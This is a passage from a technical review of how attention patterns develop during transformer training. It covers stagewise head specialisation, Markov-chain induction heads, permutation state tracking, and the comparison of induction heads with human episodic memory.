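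Results from real text have the same ambiguity as the main experiment. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) examines when language models learn to predict individual tokens in a text. It defines a token's dependency length as the shortest context that gives 90% of the predictive performance of the full context. Models learned tokens with short dependency lengths earlier, and the trend continued beyond 256 tokens. This is consistent with either a preference for near words or a preference for strong regularities, which in text often involve near words.

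### Why the heads stall together

Yüksel and colleagues explain the stages with a simpler problem, in which each group is a single position and the network has to predict a vector instead of a token. Attention depends only on position. At each position $j$ there is a target matrix $m_jB_j$, where $m_j$ is the position's importance and $B_j$ has length 1. Head $k$ gives position $j$ the attention weight $\alpha_{k,j}$ and multiplies the vector there by its value matrix $V_k$. Apart from a constant for noise, the loss is

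$$L=\frac12\sum_j\Big\|m_jB_j-\sum_k\alpha_{k,j}V_k\Big\|^2$$

Swapping the positions would not change the mathematics, so nothing in the theory depends on how near a position is. The theory shows that importance alone can produce the stages.

If attention starts out uniform and the value matrices start at zero, the value matrices change before attention does, as in the single-head model of Zucchet and colleagues. Each value matrix becomes a blend of all the targets.

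Early in training, attention to position $j$ grows in proportion to $m_j^2$ minus the average of these squares over all positions. In the simulation, the three importances $m_j$ were 2.89, 1.7 and 1, and their squares are about 8.4, 2.9 and 1. Every head therefore moves towards the first position. If the three heads are identical, they end up attending only to that position, each with value matrix $m_1B_1/3$, and these add up to the correct matrix, $m_1B_1$.

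The loss has a saddle point here, where the gradient is zero but some changes would still lower the loss. To use position 2, a head needs some attention there and some of $B_2$ in its value matrix. When both are missing, adding only one doesn't lower the loss. A small amount of attention to position 2 is enough to start the process, because the value matrix can then begin to learn $B_2$, which in turn increases attention to that position.

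Training that moves from one such stall to another is called saddle-to-saddle learning. In the simulation, the first position accounts for 68% of the initial squared error, the second for 24% and the third for 8%, so successive drops in the loss get smaller. They also take longer, with the second stage beginning at around time 25 and the third at around 300.

Heads that start exactly alike receive the same gradient at every step, so they can never learn different patterns. When Yüksel and colleagues started the heads of their simplified transformer with exactly equal attention and value matrices of zero, the model learned only one pattern. Small random differences let the heads separate. In the theory, a difference of size $\epsilon$ grows at most exponentially, so the heads stay nearly alike for at least a time proportional to $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. In the experiments, smaller initial differences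 slowed learning.

The separation also changes the value matrices of the heads that keep attending to position 1, which their attention maps don't show. When one head starts to learn $B_2$, it still has some attention on position 1, where $B_2$ is unwanted. If that attention weight is 0.2, each unit of $B_2$ in the head's value matrix adds $0.2B_2$ there. The other heads' value matrices then gain a negative $B_2$ component that cancels this contribution and fades once the head learning $B_2$ stops attending to position 1.

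The same cancellation appeared in the simplified transformer trained on Markov chains. As the second head learned group 2, the value matrices of the first and third heads became negatively aligned with that group's matrix. Their maps still showed attention to group 1, so anyone looking only at the maps would conclude that these two heads had not changed.

The proofs simplify the second stage by treating the value matrices of the remaining heads as adjusting immediately and by assuming that the departing head doesn't return to position 1. The simplified equations still closely matched a simulation of the full equations, including the temporary negative values.

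Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, found the same pattern in a problem where position carries no information. One token in each sequence, at a random position, contains a signal, and the rest are noise. Part of the signal is constant and part of it flips sign from sequence to sequence. In a simulation with two heads, both quickly learned the constant part, stalled, and then separated along the part that flips. Crowding followed by separation can therefore happen when heads attend based on content, even if no position is more informative than another.

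### Single tokens before pairs

Yüksel and colleagues used one rule for every sequence, so their network could store it in its parameters. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) gave each sequence its own Markov chain, usually with two or three possible tokens. The next token depends only on the current one, but the network has to work out the probabilities from the sequence it is reading.

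Suppose the sequence so far is A B A B B A B A. A network that counts single tokens finds four of each, so it predicts A or B with equal probability. A network that counts pairs can use the fact that the last token is A and that B followed all three earlier As. Allowing for the small sample, the best estimate of the probability that B comes next is $(3+1)/(3+2)=80\%$.

The two-layer transformers first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from single-token counts, and after a long plateau switched to pair counts. The attention maps were uniform at first. By the end of training, the first layer attended one token back, and the second attended to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token, which is how an induction head works. When the task required counts of three successive tokens, the networks used single-token counts and then pair counts before they learned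 to use triples.

In the 12-position task, the network keeps what it learns at each stage, but in the Markov chain task the pair method replaces the single-token method. The single-token stage seems to delay learning of the pair method. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains whose single-token counts gave no useful information, the networks learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) helps explain the delay by proving that solutions using too few preceding tokens are nearly stationary. The gradient at these points approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the weights get larger, so training can stay near them for a long time.

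Edelman and colleagues also found a preference for near positions that has nothing to do with how informative they are. In a simplified version of their network, the first training step changes the first layer's weight for looking $r$ places back roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{(t-r)(t-r+1)}{2}$$

where $t$ is the length of the sequence. With 100 tokens, this is 5,050 for the current token, 4,950 for one place back, 1,326 for 49 places back and 1 for 99 places back. The reason is that short lags occur more often. Every token except the first has a neighbour one place back, but only the last token has one 99 places back. The second step is the first to single out the correct lag of one place.

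On ordinary text, training usually includes predictions near the start of a sequence, so heads could learn short lags earlier merely because they occur more often. The 12-position task removes this advantage by leaving the 12 random starting tokens out of the loss, so every scored prediction has all 12 relevant tokens available.

Later in training, the first layer also gave extra weight to tokens 3, 5 and other odd distances back, both in the simplified network and in real transformers. Only the token one place back is useful for the final algorithm. Someone reading an attention map saved at that point might conclude that the algorithm combines several lags, when the extra weight is a by-product of how the gradient depends on the chains.

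Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined why attention to the previous token starts to grow. This attention can't help the second layer match pairs until that layer has also learned something. But in their chains of ten states, a state recurs two steps later about 10.8% of the time on average, slightly more than the 10% expected by chance. The state before the current one is therefore a weak clue to the next one, even without matching.

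To remove this clue, they redrew the second-to-last state of each sequence at random. In a simplified transformer, attention to the previous state then grew quadratically with training time instead of linearly. The network still learned the pair method, but more slowly. Attention to the near position starts early because the position is informative, but the finished network uses it for a different purpose, as a label that the second layer searches for.

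### When attention spreads out again

Gibson and colleagues also limited the number of chains in the training data so that a network could memorise them. The network could then predict either by counting which states follow which, as in Edelman and colleagues' experiments, or by recognising which memorised chain it was reading. Both methods can use single states or pairs of states, which makes four strategies.

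The two pair strategies have similar attention maps in the first layer, where attention goes to the previous state, but different maps in the second. A network that counts pairs uses its second layer to attend to the states that followed earlier copies of the current one, so its attention is fairly concentrated. A network that recognises chains spreads its second-layer attention over the whole sequence and averages the evidence from all the pairs.

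With fewer than about 94 chains, the network went straight from counting single states to memorising the chains. With more chains, it learned to count pairs, and with up to an estimated 7,000, it then memorised them if training went on long enough. As it switched from counting pairs to memorising, attention in the second layer went from concentrated back to diffuse while the training loss kept falling.

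A diffuse map from the end of training can thus resemble one from the beginning, but Gibson and colleagues showed the difference by patching. They took the second layer's attention output for a sequence from one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain, so its evenly spread attention had gathered enough information to identify that chain, which an untrained network's attention could not have done.

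The outcome also depended on which method developed faster. When the researchers slowed the learning of previous-state attention, without otherwise changing the network's computation, the threshold of 94 chains roughly doubled. Networks that would otherwise have learned to count pairs memorised the chains instead.

*Focus and Dilution* describes a different kind of spreading that repeats several times in one run. Its synthetic data contain four tokens, which make up 75%, 19%, 5% and 1% of the sequences. The network has one layer and no information about position, so the maps show attention between kinds of token. Attention first concentrates on the most common token. After step 550, that token attends mainly to itself, while the others gradually attend to it less.

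The attention scores fall because each score is a product of token vectors, and the vectors of the rarer tokens shrink. The network then develops a new direction in its token vectors that lets it tell the rarer tokens apart, and the cycle repeats with the second most common token. If the rarer tokens were all equally common, training could stall before the new direction appeared. Small differences in frequency let training continue, much as small differences between heads let the heads separate in the 12-position task.

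These cycles make it risky to judge progress by comparing entropy at two checkpoints. The later checkpoint could fall in a spreading phase and so have higher entropy, even though the network has learned more.

The same kind of network showed a similar pattern on text from Wikipedia. In one example, the token "continue" could attend to itself and five other tokens. Its attention spread out, concentrated on the whitespace token, spread out again, and finally concentrated on "continue" itself. The mathematical analysis covers only a single attention layer with one head, so it doesn't show whether several heads would go through these cycles together or divide the tokens between them.

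## Chains of permutations: attention fetches each step and another module applies it

In the Markov chains, each prediction depended on several earlier tokens at once. Other tasks require a series of operations, each acting on the result of the one before. A network can do such a task by writing down every intermediate result, which is called chain of thought. *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model* (Forner, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) studies a version simple enough to describe with equations. The network reads a list of actions and a starting state, then writes the state after each action.

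Each action is a permutation, a rule that maps states to states without sending any two to the same one. With three states, for example, action a might swap 1 and 2 and leave 3 alone, while action b sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Starting from state 1, the actions a, b, a lead to 2, then 3, then 3 again, because a doesn't move state 3.

The full sequence is a, b, a, 1, 2, 3, 3, and the network writes the last three tokens:

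| Output step | Current state | Action needed | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, at position 4 | a, at position 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, at position 5 | b, at position 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3, at position 6 | a, at position 3 | 3 |

The action is always three positions back, because the current state and the action it needs both move forward one position at each output step. With $L$ actions, the attention map has a stripe $L$ cells below the main diagonal, as in copying. The main experiments used 32 states, 32 different actions and lists of ten actions, so the action was always ten positions back.

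### Fetching and applying

A single attention head fetches the action. Every token has the same embedding, so the attention scores can depend only on distance. The head outputs the total weight it gives each action. In the example, uniform attention would give 2/3 to a, which occurs twice, and 1/3 to b.

An update module then applies the action. It holds one learned matrix $M_g$ for each action $g$, mixes these matrices using the attention weights $o_{i,g}$, and multiplies the mixture by the current state:

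$$\tilde M_i=\sum_g o_{i,g}M_g,\qquad z_{i+1}=\tilde M_i\,e_{x_i}$$

The vector $e_{x_i}$ has a 1 in the entry for the current state and 0 elsewhere. The result $z_{i+1}$ contains a score for every possible next state, and the network writes the state with the highest score.

The network needs both correct attention and correct matrices. If the matrices are correct but attention is uniform, the network fails at step 2. The current state is 2, which a would send to 1 and b to 3. Action a has twice the weight of b, so the network wrongly writes 1. If attention is perfect but the two matrices are swapped, the map still shows a clean stripe, but the network writes the wrong sequence, 2, 1, 2. A clean stripe shows which action the network fetches at each step, but not whether it applies that action correctly.

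Forner and colleagues therefore tracked the update module as well as attention:

| Quantity | What it measures | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | Average attention weight on the correct action | About $1/L$, or 0.1 for ten actions |
| $R$ | Agreement of each learned matrix with its own action's true permutation | About 0 |
| $S$ | Overlap of each learned matrix with the permutations of other actions | About 0 |

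A permutation can be written as a matrix with a 1 in each cell that links a state to its next state and a 0 in every other cell. $R$ is the average learned value in the cells where the action's own permutation has a 1. $S$ is the average learned value in the cells where the other actions' permutations have a 1. Unlike $A$, $R$ can exceed 1 because the learned values are scores with no upper limit.

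### A mixture of actions comes first

With equal numbers of states and actions, as in the main experiments, the three quantities follow these equations:

$$\frac{dA}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\varepsilon\,cL\,A(1-A)(R-S)$$

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\varepsilon\Big(A+\frac{1-A}{d}\Big),\qquad \frac{dS}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\varepsilon\,\frac{1-A}{d}$$

Here $\alpha$ is training time, $\eta$ is the step size, $d$ is the number of different actions, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the initial query and key vectors. The factor $\varepsilon$ is roughly the probability the network still assigns to wrong states, so learning slows as the answers improve.

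Subtracting the third equation from the second shows that $R-S$ grows at the rate $\eta\varepsilon A$, while the growth of $A$ depends on $R-S$. Attention and the update module therefore each depend on the other to learn, as attention and the output weights do in the model of Zucchet and colleagues. Learning can start because even uniform attention puts a weight of $1/L$ on the correct action.

At first, the update module receives a blend of all ten actions, so training pushes every matrix towards a mixture of permutations. With $A=0.1$ and $d=32$, only 13% of the push on each matrix is towards its own permutation, and the rest is spread over the other 31. Applying a mixture is a crude heuristic, but it can lower the loss because the next state must be reachable by one of the ten listed actions, which rules out at least 22 of the 32 states.

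While attention is still almost uniform, $R-S$ grows in proportion to time. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$A(\alpha)\approx\frac1L\exp\Big(\frac{c\,\eta^2\alpha^2}{2}\Big)$$

If attention on the correct action has risen from 0.10 to 0.11 by a certain time, it reaches about 0.15 at twice that time and 0.24 at three times that time. It then quickly concentrates on the correct lag. By the time $A$ is 0.9, about 90% of the update to each matrix is towards the right permutation, so the updates soon become accurate. $S$ levels off because the wrong actions no longer receive much weight.

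Attention stayed near its starting value for roughly the first 1,000 of 20,000 training steps. The equations closely match the average of 100 simulated runs for all three quantities, but the match is a little less impressive for attention. The original derivation assumed that the wrong positions always share the remaining weight equally, so its factor of $A^2(1-A)^2$ made attention rise too steeply. Forner and colleagues replaced it with $A(1-A)$, which fitted the simulations. The theory explains why attention stays nearly flat and then accelerates, but the exact shape of the rise comes partly from the simulated runs.

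### Ten correct steps in a row

During training, the network always sees the correct states so far. When tested, it has to continue from the states it has written itself. Permutations never merge two states, so after one mistake, correct updates still lead to a wrong final state. Only another mistake can bring the network back. If $p$ is the chance of a correct update from a correct state and $N$ is the number of states, the final state is correct with a probability of about

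$$\frac{N-1}{N}\left(\frac{Np-1}{N-1}\right)^L+\frac1N$$

For 32 states and ten actions, this gives:

| Accuracy of a single step | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final state | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A network that gets half its steps right does hardly better than guessing on the last one. Most of the improvement in final accuracy comes after single steps are 80% accurate, so steady progress on the steps looks like a sudden jump at the end of the chain. The simulations showed this jump slightly later than the theory predicted, because the spread of the scores, which is constant in the theory, grew during training.

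### How much of this was built in?

Forner and colleagues fixed much of the network by hand. They set the embeddings and value vectors, restricted attention to the actions, fed the current state straight into the update module, and gave that module a separate matrix for each action. The network learned only the query and key vectors and the entries of the matrices. A common type of feed-forward layer can carry out the same update if some of its weights are fixed, but an ordinary transformer would have to learn this arrangement. The design therefore imposes the division between fetching and applying, and the experiment provides evidence about the order in which the two parts learn.

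The choice of actions also affects how clean the stripe becomes. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that one-layer transformers can learn this kind of task. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, attention concentrates sharply and the network can handle much longer lists than those in training. With the full set of permutations, attention stays more diluted, and the network can handle lists only a constant factor longer than those in training. This may be because different actions can lead to the same state. In the three-state example, both a and b lead from state 1 to state 2, so attending to the wrong one does no harm at that step.

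### Iteration heads

Ordinary transformers can learn a similar division of labour. *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to write out the state after each item in a list. One task was to copy bits, and another was parity, where the state is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd. In a third, the next state was the previous state times the new input, plus 1, modulo 11.

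The lists had up to 32 items, so no single lag would work for all of them. The network can instead calculate where to look. Suppose the list has three items, followed by an end marker at position 4. To write the second state, the network is at position 5:

1. The first head attends to the marker and picks up its position, 4.
2. The first feed-forward layer calculates 5 − 4 + 1 = 2.
3. The second head attends to position 2 and fetches the item there.
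4. The second feed-forward layer combines this item with the previous state.

Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. The first map shows a vertical line at the marker, and the second shows a stripe. For any one list length, the stripe is the same as in Forner and colleagues' network, so one has to compare maps for lists of different lengths to distinguish a learned lag from a calculated position.

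Interventions on the trained network supported this reading. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers replaced both maps with ideal versions that put all the weight on the expected positions. When they removed the first head's attention to the marker, or the second head's attention to the matching item, accuracy dropped almost to chance.

They also took a network trained to copy and retrained only its second feed-forward layer on parity, and it reached 100% accuracy within 20 epochs. Because the query and key matrices were frozen, the network could keep fetching items in the same way while doing something different with them. This is good evidence that a stripe in the attention map doesn't identify the operation. In other cases, the value matrix and output layers also took part in the update, so the division between fetching items and operating on them isn't always this clear.

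Learning to fetch on one task can speed up learning another. Networks trained only on parity needed about 1,000 epochs to learn it, on average over 100 runs. Others trained first on the modulo-11 task for 200 epochs, formed an iteration head in that time, and then learned parity in fewer than 30 more. Cabannes and colleagues suspect that parity is slow to learn from scratch because the many methods that solve it pull the weights in different directions. Fewer methods work for the modulo-11 task because the order of the inputs matters.

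Some networks with small hidden states learned a variant in which the second head attended only to every other item. The first head had copied each item into the next position as the network read the list, so each position the second head attended to supplied two items. From the second head's attention map alone, the network would seem to skip half the list.

Parity also has a shortcut, since uniform attention is enough to add up all the bits at once. With hidden states of 32 numbers and lists of up to 32 bits, networks that gave the answer directly did better than networks that wrote out the steps. Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee an iteration head, since a one-layer transformer learned to write the correct parities without one.

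### Steps spread over layers

A network that has to answer at once can't write intermediate results in its output and read them back, but it can carry out operations one after another in successive layers. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied this with lists of linked pairs. Given the pairs C D, B C and A B and the query A, the network has to follow the links from A to B, C and D, and give the whole chain in a single output. The full list contains four such chains, so the network can't simply pick the only plausible ending.

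One of the networks had 24 layers with one head each and learned chains with four links, from A to E. The head in layer 14 connected the two items in each pair, so that the position holding B also contained information about A. The head in layer 21 used that information to find B from the query. Together these two heads formed an induction head. The heads in layers 22, 23 and 24 then fetched C, D and E. To see this order, one has to follow the same query through the maps of successive layers, because no single map shows the sequence as a diagonal.

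The heads also developed in this order during training. From checkpoints ten epochs apart, Muşat estimated that average attention on the four successive links passed 0.5 at around epochs 450, 467, 485 and 522, after a long period of slow learning. Later heads reused what earlier ones had fetched, so a head for C had little useful input until the network could find B.

This is only one network, but in a separate experiment with shallower networks, errors on the individual links fell in the same order in all 64 runs. Training scored those networks on every item in the chain. When it scored only the last item, none of 64 networks learned even three links. The fixed order therefore seems to depend both on training that rewards the early links by themselves and on the later links requiring the early ones.

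Muşat worked out the circuits by inspecting the maps, then checked them with ablations. In the 24-layer network, replacing the maps with simplified ones that kept only the proposed links raised the error from 0.031 to 0.045, so the links account for most of what the network does. Three 12-layer networks trained on three links were all accurate but used different circuits. Each began by connecting the items within pairs and used four heads, though three would have been enough.

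A model can sometimes follow a chain with fewer layers than links. Under simplifying assumptions, Muşat proved that a chain of $D$ links needs at least $\log_3(2D)$ layers, so four links need at least two. The bound grows slowly because all positions work in parallel. While the query retrieves B, the position holding B can retrieve C, and each layer can at most triple the stretch of chain that a position has information about. The bound doesn't account for the causal mask or the limited size of the hidden states, so real networks may need more layers.

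### Combining actions without visiting every state

Permutations allow a similar shortcut. Take the actions a, b, a, b from the three-state example. Doing a and then b swaps 1 and 3 and leaves 2 alone. The second half of the list does the same, so the whole list returns every state to where it started. Combining the actions this way gives the final state without working out the states in between. A network that joins neighbouring groups of actions in every layer doubles the group length each time, so seven layers are enough for 100 actions. Applying one action per layer would take about 100 layers.

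*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) looked for such methods in language models, mostly Pythia models with 160 million parameters. The models read 100 permutations of three or five objects and had to give the order of the objects after each one, without seeing their earlier answers. The paper reports two algorithms. In the associative algorithm, the model joins groups as above. In the parity-associative algorithm, it first works out whether the final order takes an odd or even number of swaps to reach, then finds the rest of the answer by joining groups.

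The parity step is a partial shortcut. Action a is a single swap, so it is odd, and b is equivalent to two swaps, so it is even. The parity of the result depends only on how many odd actions are in the list, not on their order. With three objects, knowing the parity narrows six possible arrangements to three and doubles the success rate of a random guess. With five objects, 60 of the 120 arrangements remain.

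Attention maps helped distinguish the algorithms. In the early layers of parity-associative models, some heads attended almost exclusively to odd actions. Li, Guo and Andreas scored each head by the share of list lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd actions than to even ones. The highest scores in the parity-associative models were 90% for three objects and 84% for five, while no head in the associative models scored above 6%.

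The maps showed less clearly how the models joined groups. In associative models, the strongest links formed a tree, with wider gaps between positions in later layers, as expected from the algorithm. But the tree appeared only after the researchers discarded all weights below 0.95 and most of the remaining links, and it still had redundant and crossing branches.

Patching gave better evidence. The researchers changed the first action in a list, restored the original hidden states for the first part of the list at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. In both kinds of model, the part that no longer affected the answer grew roughly exponentially with each layer. If the models had applied one action per layer, it would have grown by one position per layer. In parity-associative models, restoring the hidden states in the middle layers could bring back part of the answer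 but with the wrong parity, because the final position had already received the parity of the altered list.

Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of step-by-step simulation. They also point out that the two algorithms would produce the results they saw, but the results don't prove that the models use them, so the real computation may be messier. Step-by-step simulation is practical for a shallow network when it writes out each intermediate state and feeds it back in, which these models didn't have to do.

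During training, associative models improved on parity and the full order together, whereas parity-associative models mastered parity over the whole list before they learned the order. Sometimes the sequence of training examples alone determined which algorithm a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, but first training them on parity alone shifted them towards the parity-associative one.

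High accuracy could hide the difference between associative and parity-associative models. In one experiment, five GPT-2 models trained on lists of up to 25 permutations all solved them perfectly. When the lists grew to 50, only the associative models could already handle the extra length.

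## Language models in early training: recency, previous tokens and induction heads

Language models train on ordinary text, for which nobody can list the correct cells of an attention map in advance. Even so, nearly all of them develop induction heads soon after training starts. When a text contains "a b c" and then "a b" again, these heads attend from the second b to c, and the model predicts that c will follow again. Edelman and colleagues also found induction heads in their two-layer networks trained on Markov chains.

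### Two heads on "a b c a b"

Number the tokens 1 to 5, so that the second b is at position 5 and c is at position 3. A single head can't connect them from the tokens alone. Its score compares what position 5 holds (b) with what position 3 holds (c), and neither contains the information that c came after b. The usual solution takes two heads in different layers:

1. At position 3, a previous-token head attends to position 2 and adds the identity of b to the vector at position 3. That vector now holds both "c" and "preceded by b".
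2. At position 5, an induction head in a later layer produces a query that matches "preceded by b", so it attends to position 3.
3. The induction head copies c to the output, which makes c more likely as the next token.

At position 4, the second a, the induction head attends to position 2 in the same way. Its attention therefore moves forward one position per step, staying two places behind the query. For a repeated block of $n$ tokens, the induction head's stripe lies $n-1$ cells below the main diagonal, and the previous-token head's stripe lies one cell below the diagonal.

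A second method produces the same induction stripe without a previous-token head. At the second b, an early head attends to the first b and copies its position, 2. A later head then uses that position to attend to the next one, 3. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of this method in GPT-2, which adds position information to its token vectors. The induction head's map alone doesn't show which method a model uses.

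Real circuits also tend to have more than two heads. The circuit in the two-layer language model of *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) combines two previous-token heads, two induction heads and a head that attends to the current token.

To find induction heads, researchers measure a prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens, which a model can't predict from its knowledge of language. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, use 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. For a block of $n$ tokens, the score is

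$$P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{n+i,\,i+1}$$

Position $n+i$ holds the same token as position $i$, so the score is the average attention weight on the token that followed the first occurrence. Fittschen and colleagues put chance at 1/128, or about 0.008, and count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3. They count a head as a previous-token head if its average weight on the preceding position is above 0.5. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses a similar test and reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score at least 0.3, and some reach 0.98.

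The score measures only where a head attends. An induction head must also raise the probability of the token it attends to, so Olsson and colleagues measure copying separately.

### A bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning, or how much a model's predictions improve with more context, by subtracting the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th. This gain was below 0.15 nats until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. A gain of 0.4 means that the model typically assigns the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it assigns the correct 50th token.

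Prefix-matching scores rose during the same period of training, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models had no such bump, formed no induction heads and gained little from context.

Changes in individual predictions fit the same explanation. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" after its first appearance. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

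This is good evidence that the heads and the gain are connected, but something else could have caused both. Models trained on the same dataset also saw the same text in the same order, which makes their shared timing weaker evidence. But Olsson and colleagues repeated the small-model runs on a different dataset and got the same result, and no scheduled change in the training settings explained the timing.

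They then changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at one position with the key before it:

$$k'_j=\lambda k_j+(1-\lambda)k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. In the example, the key at position 3 now contains information about b from the start, so one head can do what otherwise takes two. One-layer models with this change developed the gain from context, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they did without the change. This supports the idea that combining a token with its predecessor normally delays the event. It is weaker evidence about induction heads specifically, because mixed keys also make it easier to use pairs of tokens in other ways.

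Ablation gives the most direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small models, while holding the attention maps of later heads fixed. In models with only attention layers, almost all the gain from context came from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward layers, induction heads clearly contributed, but it was harder to establish how much. The team did not ablate heads in large models, so the evidence there is mostly correlation and the resemblance to small models.

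In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the previous-token head's map in two-layer models with perfect attention to the previous token. This recovered 99% of the performance that the models lost without the head. A simple ideal map for the induction head recovered only about 65%, plus another 10% when it also accounted for matches on two successive tokens. The textbook description is therefore almost complete for the previous-token head but leaves out part of what the induction head does.

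Some induction heads also match by meaning. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 on random tokens. When the same passage appeared in English, French and German, this head attended to the words in earlier versions that corresponded to the next word. Its attention map was roughly diagonal, with deviations where the languages order their words differently, much like the translation grids of Bahdanau and colleagues.

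### Attention by distance from the match

The prefix-matching score looks at one position only. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, measured attention at every distance from the matching token, using the lag curves of memory research. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch and gave them the 500 most frequent tokens in random order, followed by the same 500 in the same order. With $N=500$, the value at lag $l$ for one sequence is

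$$S_l=\frac{1}{N-2|l|}\sum_{s=|l|+1}^{N-|l|}a_{N+s,\,s+l}$$

Here $a_{N+s,\,s+l}$ is the attention score from the second copy of token $s$ to the token $l$ places after its first copy, where $l$ is the lag. For the second b in "a b c a b", lag 0 is the first b, lag +1 is c and lag −1 is the first a. The team averaged the curves over ten random orders to reduce the influence of word meanings. Because the values are scores instead of weights, they can be negative and need not sum to 1.

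They selected the heads whose curve between lags −10 and +10 was highest at +1. To measure recency, they left out the lags from −50 to +50 and fitted a straight line to the rest. A positive slope means that the head favours later parts of the first list, which are closer to the current token. For the smaller model (124 million parameters) trained on Wikipedia text, the results were:

| Training step | Heads highest at lag +1 | Mean induction score | Mean recency slope |
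|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 |
| 2,000 | 16 | 0.0019 | 0.0018 |
| 3,000 | 19 | 0.0015 | 0.0032 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 0.0024 | 0.0029 |

The recency slope rises from zero and levels off near step 3,000. It starts at zero because GPT-2's learned position vectors are random at first. During training, the vectors of nearby positions become more alike, which lets attention favour recent tokens. In a model without position vectors, the slope stayed at zero and only six heads attended most strongly at lag +1. That model predicted text equally well, with a perplexity of 19.8.

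The induction score here is the share of all the weight in the map that falls on lag +1. Uniform attention over the 1,000 tokens would give 0.0007, the value at step 0, and the highest possible score is about 0.5, because nothing in the first list has an earlier match. At the average score of 0.0024, these heads give the next item only about 0.5% of their weight during the second list. Most of them would fall far short of the 0.3 threshold that Fittschen and colleagues use. The selection rule is also loose. If the highest of the 21 lags were random in each head, about 7 of the model's 144 heads would qualify, so the four that qualify at step 0 are not evidence of induction.

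Mistry and colleagues' counts of induction heads jump from 3 to 19 between steps 500 and 1,000, although they describe the development as gradual and write that the number didn't change. In a model trained on a larger sample of web text, the average induction score rose from 0.0003 to 0.03 over the same interval. The checkpoints are too sparse to show how smooth the rise was, but much of it happened within 500 steps.

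The models' predictions changed at about the same time. The team showed them 500 random tokens followed by a repeat of one token from the middle of the list, then measured the probability that each list token would come next. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the token that had followed the repeated one in the list (lag +1) had grown roughly tenfold. Removing the heads with induction scores above 0.01, about 5% of the total, eliminated the preference for neighbouring tokens. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect, especially in the models trained on web text. A few heads therefore produce this preference in the trained model, even though many more have a slight peak at lag +1.

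Recency and the preference for the next item grew together in the same group of heads. In Salvatore and Zhang's smaller recall networks, by contrast, attention shifted away from the end of the list as the diagonal appeared.

### How close is the match with human recall?

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compared similar curves with human free recall. In the published GPT-2 model, induction heads scored tokens near the match higher than distant ones, and later tokens higher than earlier ones. People show both preferences when they move from one recalled word to the next.

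The team fitted the CMR memory model to each head's curve by adjusting four parameters, including how fast the model's context drifts during study and during recall. For comparison, they fitted bell-shaped curves with the same number of parameters. Across 12 language models, the mean squared error for the 20 strongest induction heads averaged 0.11 with CMR and 1.0 with the bell curve.

In Pythia, the fitted drift speeds rose early in training, while the loss on repeated random sequences was falling fast. In CMR, faster drift makes recall depend more on a word's immediate neighbours. At the maximum speed of 1, with no return of the study context, recall goes through the list in order. The heads did not reach this extreme, and their values were in the range that other researchers have fitted to people.

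A good fit to CMR doesn't identify the algorithm, though. CMR also fitted a head whose curve peaked at lag 0, meaning the head attended to the earlier copy of the token. CMR's structure resembles the second route to an induction head, in which the first head retrieves where the token appeared before, but a circuit with a previous-token head could produce the same curve.

The resemblance to human recall is also incomplete. In the heads that Mistry and colleagues trained, the preference for neighbours faded within about two to four tokens after the match and had no comparable slope before it, whereas human recall favours neighbours in both directions and over much longer ranges.

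Ji-An and colleagues also removed the 10% of heads that fitted CMR best and tested the models on ordinary web text. Most models then gained less from context than they did with random heads removed, most clearly those that had gained the most to begin with, such as GPT-2 and Qwen-7B. The heads therefore matter outside artificial lists, but the experiment removed everything they do, so it can't establish that their human-like curve helps.

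### What sets the timing?

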